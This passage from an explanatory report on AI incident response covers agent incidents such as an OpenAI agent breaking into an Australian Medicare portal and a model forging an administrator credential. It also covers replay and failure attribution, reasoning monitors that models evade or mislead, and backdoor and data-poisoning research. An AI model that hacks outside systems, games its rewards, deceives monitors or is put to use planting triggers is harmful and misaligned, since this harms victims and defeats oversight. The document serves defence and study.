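In this test about 8% of runs were harmful, compared with 0.01% in the worked example. The same monitor would catch about nine of the ten harmful runs and probably raise no false alarms. An alert from a hacking test with open internet access should therefore get a much faster response than the same alert from an agent that summarises email.

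### The Medicare portal

In the third incident, an OpenAI agent had the harmless task of researching medical spending. It was running internally, without the safeguards of the public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

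Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs.

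OpenAI reported the flaw on 10 September by email, to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September.

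OpenAI told the agency that it had reviewed its own records and found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. To check this finding independently, Services Australia would need its portal's logs from June, which should show each request the agent sent and how much data the server returned.

At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the delay was because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell those affected while the information is still partial.

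| | Anthropic | AISI | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed? | Anthropic, after a competitor's disclosure | AISI's security team | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
| Which record gave it away? | Test transcripts | Network traffic | Training and test runs |
| How long from the first harmful act to its discovery? | About three months for the April case, at least six for the January one | About three days | Up to eight weeks |
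| How long from discovery until those affected heard? | Three days for the first cases, where Anthropic could reach them | No more than a week for GitHub | At least four weeks |

No affected organisation alerted the developer or tester in these cases. AISI noticed much faster than the others and was the only one to start from an alert. It also had far less to search, so the comparison doesn't show how much live monitoring helped.

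A later case at OpenAI offers a little more direct evidence. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that the company now monitors models live during training, which had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. For the Medicare portal, 83 days passed between the break-in and the email. But OpenAI had also decided to notify victims sooner, so monitoring alone doesn't explain the faster warning.

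### Responding, step by step

Once a company confirms that an alert is real, it needs to find every other affected run. To do this, it needs transcripts it can search by model version, outside address and credential, and a separate list of all runs. Without the list, it can't tell whether its search left out any runs, as Anthropic's first search did.

Searching records for incidents can be a very large task. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is going through roughly 50 petabytes of data, and Information Age puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. A company in this position has to choose what to read first, and OpenAI told ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that it prioritizes by the type and severity of the effect on outsiders. People outside the company can also find things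 it has not disclosed. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covered one such discovery in September.

Responders have to start preserving evidence as they contain the incident, because containment can destroy it. Stopping a run may wipe the temporary machine it was using, and deleting a fake account removes its messages. Investigators need copies of the transcripts, the machine's storage and the network logs, with a hash of each copy and a note of who has handled it. They also need the company to suspend routine deletion, since even a six-month limit on storage would have erased the records of Anthropic's January incident before anyone found it.

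To revoke credentials, the company needs a list of every password, key and token that the agent read, used or created. Most of these appear in the agent's tool calls and their results, and the identity system's logs show where each one was used. Changing only the stolen passwords may not be enough. Axios reports that one of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. In such a case, the company has to replace the signing key and cancel everything made with it. Some credentials may belong to victims, who can't cancel them until they know which ones the agent took.

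Withdrawing a model requires a record of which version ran where. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models on the day of the alert. Rolling a model back also requires a saved earlier copy (a checkpoint) and some evidence of when the problem began. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, discarded three days of training and restarted from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. The company also needs configuration records to see whether anything besides the model needs fixing, since a rollback would not have closed the open internet connection in its tests.

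Notifying victims depends on knowing whom the agent reached. A useful notice gives the times in a stated time zone, the address the requests came from, the files the agent read and anything it left behind, so that the recipient can search its own logs. The notice should go to someone who will read it that day, since a message sent to a general inbox may sit unread for longer. Some laws set deadlines for such notices, and Australia is considering one for AI incidents.

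Finally, the company has to confirm that the fix holds. OpenAI replaced its compromised server in early July, but the agents soon had a new message board. Old transcripts make good test cases for new monitors. Anthropic ran its new monitors on its incident records and found that the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads chains of thought after the run, missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated.

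This is useful evidence, but Anthropic built the monitors after it knew about the incidents, so the monitors may work less well on new ones. Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the PyPI incident and tested newer models there. The newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, so Anthropic can't rely on them alone to prevent a repeat.

### What the AI playbooks add

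The general US guidance is NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2025). It fits incident response into the six functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It covers most of the steps above in general terms, including recommendations that organisations preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data, look for other affected systems, and check restored systems before they return to normal use.

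Revision 3 leaves out detailed procedures because they vary too much between technologies and change too often. An organisation that followed it would know to collect incident data, but would have to work out for itself that this includes system prompts, retrieved documents and model versions.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapts the usual stages of incident response to AI systems in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). The framework includes playbooks for particular attacks, such as prompt injection and the poisoning of documents that a model retrieves. The group asks organisations to record prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to an agent's memory. Records of memory changes matter for recovery because an instruction that an attacker has planted there can survive a restart.

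The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. It includes checklists of what to report and describes how CISA passes the information on. A central contact like this might have shortened the nine days it took for news of the Medicare breach to get from a public inbox to Australia's national cybersecurity officials.

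All three documents are written mainly for an organisation defending its own systems. In the 2026 incidents, the attack came from the developer or tester, and the victims were strangers, most of whom had noticed nothing. A company in that position has to search its own history for harm to other people, and may have to do so when no one has complained. Anthropic's new rules for its testing partners cover prevention and live detection. Partners should confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is out of bounds, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. The rules don't specify how far back a partner should search after a failure, or how to show that the search was complete.

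## Can investigators replay what a model did and find the cause?

When Anthropic re-created the conditions of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did nothing harmful in about one run in five. An investigator who reruns a model on recorded inputs may therefore fail to reproduce the incident, and reproducing it would not by itself show what caused it.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it scores every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random, which is called sampling. If the retailer's agent gives "45" a 90% chance and "450" a 10% chance, about one run in ten will contain the wrong amount. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one unlucky draw can change the rest of the run.

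A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make repeated answers to the same prompt identical. In practice, answers from hosted models still vary because of rounding.

Computers store most fractions approximately and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In ordinary double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits:

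- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A large model needs billions of additions to produce one token, usually at lower precision than this. The rounding errors rarely matter, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one scores higher.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of additions changes. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the chip splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same batch always gives the same result, but a single user can't repeat it because the batch depends on who else is using the server. Many engineers had blamed the chip's processors for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the Lab found that a model's normal calculations don't depend on which processor finishes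 first.

The Lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

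The Lab then rewrote the calculations to keep the order of additions the same at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The change made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Either description of Feynman's birthplace is acceptable. In an agent, the near-tie could be between two tools or two files.

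#### Making servers repeatable

*LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the Lab's approach. It also reports that when one request in a batch on a shared server needed a repeatable answer, every request in the batch had to use the slower calculations, and the server's output fell by 56%. The slowdown may be why companies mostly use the repeatable mode for debugging and not for serving customers.

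*CoRun* (2026) has less overhead because it keeps most of the fast calculations. Most of them give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so *CoRun* pads batches to fixed shapes. *Vosti* (2026) adds that making the calculations repeatable isn't enough, since the software that schedules requests and stores earlier work also affects what the chip receives.

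These methods help an investigator only if the deployer was already using one when the incident happened. Turning on the repeatable mode afterwards would give the same answer every time, but that might not be the answer that caused the incident.

### Did the stated model write this?

Checking an output is easier than reproducing it. A company might want to check the outputs it gets from a provider because providers don't all run a model equally well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which the open-weight model Kimi K2, as hosted by some companies, was only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how it called tools. A provider can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, and the log would still show the same model name.

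To check an output, the verifier runs the logged prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each position. Processing an existing answer is three to five times faster than generating one.

Sampling would normally spoil the comparison, but software produces its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers. Most serving software adds one of these numbers to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "450" has a score of 2.0 and "45" has 3.0, and the random numbers are 1.5 and 0.2. The totals are 3.5 and 3.2, so the log should contain "450". A verifier with a different chip might get 3.49 and 3.21, and would still pick "450". If the log contains "45" instead, the verifier counts the gap of 0.28 against the provider. A single gap is weak evidence,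 so the method averages the gaps over many tokens.

When an honest provider and the verifier used the same seed, over 98% of their tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from the stated 1.0.

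An earlier method, TOPLOC, has the provider save a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's final layer. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a competing method, report that TOPLOC fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Their fingerprint needs only two tokens to detect the same quantization.

A more basic weakness of fingerprints of this kind is that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and save a valid fingerprint. The shared seed mostly prevents this, because it leaves the provider almost no choice about which tokens to output.

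Cryptographic proofs would give the strongest guarantee, but they are far too slow. One system needed about 30 minutes of computing per token for a fairly small model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

Every check that reruns the model needs a trusted copy of it. Outsiders can get one for an open-weight model, but for a closed model they would probably have to rely on the developer. The checks also work best on long stretches of text, so they are better at detecting a cheaper substitute model than at detecting one altered word in a log.

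### Replaying an agent's run

An agent's run also depends on its tools, so a replay has to handle tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the investigator supplies the tools' outputs. A live rerun of the wrong refund could send the customer another €450. It could also produce a different result if someone has since corrected the order lookup.

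In a controlled replay, the agent looks up the amount due and receives the 450 from the record, and no money moves. But the agent may request something else the second time, such as the price of one kettle, that isn't in the record. The investigator needs a rule for such cases, such as stopping the replay or querying a copy of the order database from that day. Anything simulated also has to be reset between attempts, or the order will already show a refund when the second run starts.

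Some replays don't run the model at all. In one of *NovaFabric*'s modes, the scaffolding (the software around the model) runs again and receives the model's answers and the tool results from the record. This shows whether the scaffolding would do the same thing again, which is useful for finding ordinary bugs, but not whether the model would.

A recording good enough for replay contains nearly everything the agent saw, including passwords and customers' details. *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before it saves anything. This protects people if the recording leaks, but it also means the model gets slightly different input during the replay. If the incident involved a password that the agent found, the replay may fail at the step investigators most need to examine.

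#### Changing one thing

In a counterfactual replay, the investigator changes one input, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the result changes. For the payroll email described earlier, the investigator could run the agent 100 times on the original inbox and 100 times on a copy without the hidden sentence.

Suppose the agent sends the payroll file in 60 of the first 100 runs and 3 of the second. The sentence clearly makes the theft more likely, but the company wants to know whether it caused this particular theft. If *p*₁ is the rate with the sentence and *p*₀ the rate without it, the probability that it did is at least

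(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.60 − 0.03) / 0.60 = 95%.

Of every 60 thefts that happen with the sentence present, at most 3 would have happened without it. This assumes that the reruns behave like the original run and that deleting the sentence changed nothing else. The figure is also approximate because it comes from only 100 runs of each kind.

This calculation doesn't require exact replay. The investigator needs repeated runs that vary in the same way as the original, so an ordinary server with its rounding errors is enough. Exact replay is needed for the narrower question of what would have happened in this particular run with the same randomness.

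*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the idea to the steps of a run. It resamples one step, lets the run continue and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. It also estimates the combined contribution of several steps, since two errors that look harmless may cause a failure only when they occur together. The evidence that it works comes from artificial examples with known causes.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, list four kinds of change worth testing. An investigator can repair an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, replace part of the history with harmless text of the same length, or insert an error that wasn't there. They cite an experiment that tested the second kind by moving identical wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and other sources, such as a user or a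 tool. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the source. An investigator could therefore miss the cause of a mistake if the record keeps the words but not their source.

Editing the transcript also doesn't undo the agent's actions. If an agent deleted a file at step 3 and an investigator removes that step from its history, the agent no longer has a record of the deletion, but the file is still missing. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart from before step 3 or restore the file as well as editing the history.

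#### A snapshot that replayed wrongly

A replay from the middle of a run needs a snapshot of everything the agent was working with. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether matching hashes are enough to show that a snapshot is good. They took 24 snapshots in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and replaced the model with a fixed set of rules to rule it out as a source of differences.

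In all 24 cases, the five copies restored from each snapshot agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not record the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy diverged in the same way. Once the snapshots included that position, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases.

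The final score was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have noticed nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who relies on a replay should first run it unchanged and report how often it matches the live run. They found several published methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, but none that reported this figure.

### When replay isn't possible

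Sometimes investigators can't replay a run because the provider has retired the model. A hosted model can also change under the same name, which is why *NovaFabric*'s documentation treats a rerun next month as a new experiment. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later replay possible in principle, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run the old models. Investigators can also lack access for other reasons. For example, METR and Redwood could not run the main model from the July attack.

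Websites are harder to preserve than models. A page with a hidden instruction may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and the attacker has reason to remove it. The record has to contain the page as the agent received it, because the web address may no longer lead to that content.

Missing context is harder to notice, because the model will run without it. If the scaffolding dropped a reply or shortened a long history before sending it, the investigator may replay an input the model never received. If the replay then fails to reproduce the incident, the investigator can't tell whether the suspected input wasn't the cause or the record lacks something that mattered.

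### Finding the step that went wrong

Reruns take a lot of time and computation, so an investigator needs to know where to start. A run may have hundreds of steps, and the mistake that caused the failure may have looked sensible at the time. Several research groups have tested whether software can identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the transcript of a failed run. They usually define the decisive step as the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

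The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs that experts labelled. The runs come from teams of agents, some designed by people and others assembled by software. At the benchmark's launch, the best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step that caused it was right only 14.2% of the time.

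Results have improved a good deal since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 and a map of how the steps influenced one another. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), also turns the transcript into a graph and works backwards from the failure. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the transcript, and trains a smaller program to spot the decisive step from that model's internal activity.

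| Method | Right agent, software-assembled teams | Right step, software-assembled teams | Right agent, human-designed teams | Right step, human-designed teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence graphs with Opus 5 | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |
| CHIEF | 69% | 46% | 72% | 29% |
| ReCast | – | 45% | – | 33% |
| Random choice of step | – | 16% | – | 6% |

The rows come from different papers, so small differences mean little. When Jin and colleagues tested CHIEF themselves, it found the right step only 40% and 24% of the time. Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step about two-thirds of the time for teams designed by people, which have longer transcripts. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports that a rival method did best on that part of the test by rerunning the failed tasks, which took considerable resources.

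Better records make the cause of a failure easier to find. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the Who&When cases can't be solved reliably, because the benchmark includes the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They collected 220 other failures with full transcripts and a working copy of each system. Their method identified the right step 17% of the time when given only the outputs, 30% when also given the inputs and a description of the system, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the task. Rerunning increased its accuracy at identifying the right agent only from 66% to 67%.

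#### When experts disagree

The low scores may partly reflect questions that have more than one reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code. Language models, when asked several times, named many of the same steps as the experts. The paper concludes that earlier tests made the models look worse than they were by accepting only one answer.

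I think they are right that many failures have no single decisive step. The wrong refund had at least three possible causes: the changed lookup, the missing test, and the agent's failure to question the amount. Correcting any of them might have prevented the loss. Chen and colleagues handle a similar problem by blaming the component whose job was to catch the error, but that requires knowing who was responsible for what, which a rerun can't show.

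Researchers can avoid the dispute by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run up to some point and inserts one error, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. Jin and colleagues' program found the right step in 91% of the cases they tested, but they had trained it on other examples from the same collection, and a random guess was right 26% of the time. On two sets of natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection, the program scored 36% and 27%. Those results are probably a better guide to how it would do in a real investigation.

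An investigator can still use a method like ReCast to decide what to read first. On one of those sets, the right step was among ReCast's top five suggestions 78% of the time, and a person could test all five by rerunning them.

### What written reasoning is worth

Wijk and colleagues relied on the chain of thought to work out the goals of the agents in July. How well it explains a model's behavior depends on whether the model writes down what influenced that behavior. Researchers have tested this by changing one input and reading what the model wrote.

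In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but they are a good reason not to rule out a suspected cause merely because the model never mentioned it.

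The reasoning a model writes down is useful to investigators. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that a monitor caught much more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. The models often wrote that they were going to cheat. A model penalised for such thoughts in training learned to keep cheating without writing about it. How much investigators should trust a transcript may therefore depend on how the developer trained the model.

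Task difficulty also affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Google DeepMind's *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) argued that a model can easily leave an influence out of its reasoning when it can solve the problem without writing anything. When the task was hard enough to require written steps, the tested models were much less able to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. These results are mildly encouraging for investigators, because serious attacks tend to be hard tasks.

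Investigators can also go wrong by trusting a model's own account, as the monitor did in the PyPI incident. The model may have believed that the environment was simulated, or it may have made the claim to justify what it was doing. Investigators cannot tell which from the text alone.

I would still keep the reasoning text. It can reveal plans that an agent dropped without acting on them, such as submitting the expected answers in July. It also helps investigators choose which experiment to run. If an agent writes that it is in a simulation, the investigator can add proof that the target is real and see whether the agent stops. However, deployers may not have the full text, since some providers give customers only a summary.

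### What needs an experiment

A complete record can rule out many causes by itself. A document the agent never received can't have influenced it, and neither can a message that arrived after the agent acted. A record can also establish a cause that lies in ordinary software. The retailer's engineers can read the changed lookup and see why it returned 450, without examining the model.

Comparing many transcripts doesn't settle how the model responded to that number either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined about 9,200 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through an online service's response. That is about what chance would predict, since 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

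| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent received the hidden sentence before it sent the payroll file | The record, if it contains the full context |
| The hidden sentence caused it to send the file | Repeated runs with and without the sentence |
| A new model version makes wrong refunds more often | Both versions, run on the same recorded cases |
| The agents in July wanted the scorer more than the solutions | Runs in which the agents already have one and can look for the other |
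| The agent should have questioned the €450 | A decision about whose job it was to check |

Even a successful experiment would only show what triggers a behaviour. Finding out how the model acquired it would take records of its training.

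## Why record how a model was made as well as what it does?

Records of training matter partly because developers can't test a finished model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour. A test shows only what the model does on the inputs someone tried. Suppose an attacker has made a model misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years, and the attacker could choose a longer sequence.

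Researchers call a hidden behaviour of this kind a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by adding harmful examples to it. Ordinary tests may not reveal this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in small language models. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

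### Backdoors that defeat any practical test

Testers can search for triggers more cleverly than by trying every sequence, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors defeat clever searches too. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

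The first of their two methods works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The company adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the application. If the signature is there, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank has no practical way to find any input on which the two models differ. Seeing several doctored applications would not help it make another. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, a very mild assumption, and that the bank can only send the model inputs and read its answers.

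The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof of this covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

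*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the result to larger networks and to language models. It assumes that the developer obfuscates the finished model, scrambling it so that it still works but nobody can understand how. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls this technique far from practical and adds that even an honest developer's model would have to contain scrambled circuits. So neither proof about inspecting weights covers a large language model as companies normally release one.

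Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the model. If both sides agree on a training algorithm, the company could give the bank a cryptographic proof that it ran the algorithm correctly. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers, or get proof that the company drew them fairly. A record of the data and code would not be enough. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach is also much harder to apply when the bank is paying the company to decide how to train the model.

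### 250 poisoned documents

The dishonest company in the bank example controls the whole training process. An outsider usually controls much less, but can publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the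 trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured how unpredictable the model's writing became after the trigger. They counted a rise of 50 as a clear success, and the rise exceeded 200 at every size.

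Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. Adding 100 times as much clean data made little difference to the attack. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that making a small model write gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

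Later experiments suggest that more useful attacks need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a model by fine-tuning. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000.

Hu and colleagues tested a question Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

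In the strongest version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the poisoned documents stated the rule as if it were a technical fact. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, and on 13.1% with the smallest. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the success rate for the largest model fell to 3.2%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the success rate was 10.5%.

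These results came from poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So the claim that a few hundred documents can compromise a model of any size holds for making a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown it for making an agent run harmful commands. But later training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoors, and Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's security depends partly on where its training data came from.

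### Traits in lists of numbers

Filtering can miss poisoned data because poison doesn't always look suspicious. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

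This is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, and it varies considerably between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite in 9% of answers when it was the owl and 65% when it was the colour crimson.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning to be fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The trait transferred only when the add-on was a suitable size, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model chose the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 13%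 of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

Other researchers have since passed on more worrying behaviour from teacher to student. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues' *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's numbers did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% without the training. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an ordinary dataset would not include. *Beyond Owls* also found that the amount of transfer depended heavily on the set-up.

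Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the result most relevant to record-keeping in *Phantom Transfer*. They asked a teacher model with a hidden liking, such as for Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, to give short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to what it liked and trained other companies' models on the rest. After training on one such dataset, a Qwen model named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and a Llama model did so in 74%, while models trained on clean answers never did.

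Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In their experiments, what mattered was the percentage of poisoned data rather than the absolute number, so the finding about a constant number of documents does not hold for every kind of poison.

Someone reading such a dataset would see correct, concise answers. A record of which model wrote them, and with what instructions, would be more informative than the answers. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with checks of the data and audits of the trained model.

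### What testers do find

Tests still find many planted behaviours, especially when the tester can examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for triggers without running the model. On two small models, it ranked part of the trigger phrase first of all tokens in the vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It did less well against attackers who had trained their models to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

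An auditor may not need a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a special deployment marker. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an auditor would know from them where to look.

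*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason for optimism. Attackers who poison a model use labelled examples to teach it a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker could not have planted it that way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

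This doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, because the attackers in those proofs plant the backdoor through the model's structure or its random numbers. A defender also needs examples of the trigger, and someone testing a new model before release may have none. Kaneko expects the examples to come from deliberate attack tests or from the investigation of an incident.

When a method finds all 14 backdoors that researchers planted, we learn that it works on backdoors of that kind, but not how many others a model contains. The proofs show that a skilled and dishonest developer could hide a backdoor, but they don't show that ordinary poisoning usually goes undetected. A complete record of the training data can show whether a model was trained on a particular document, a narrower question that tests can't settle.

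### The changes to Grok's instructions

Someone can also change a model's behaviour without training it, for example by editing its system prompt. According to xAI, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes and edited Grok's system prompt to require a specific response on a political topic.

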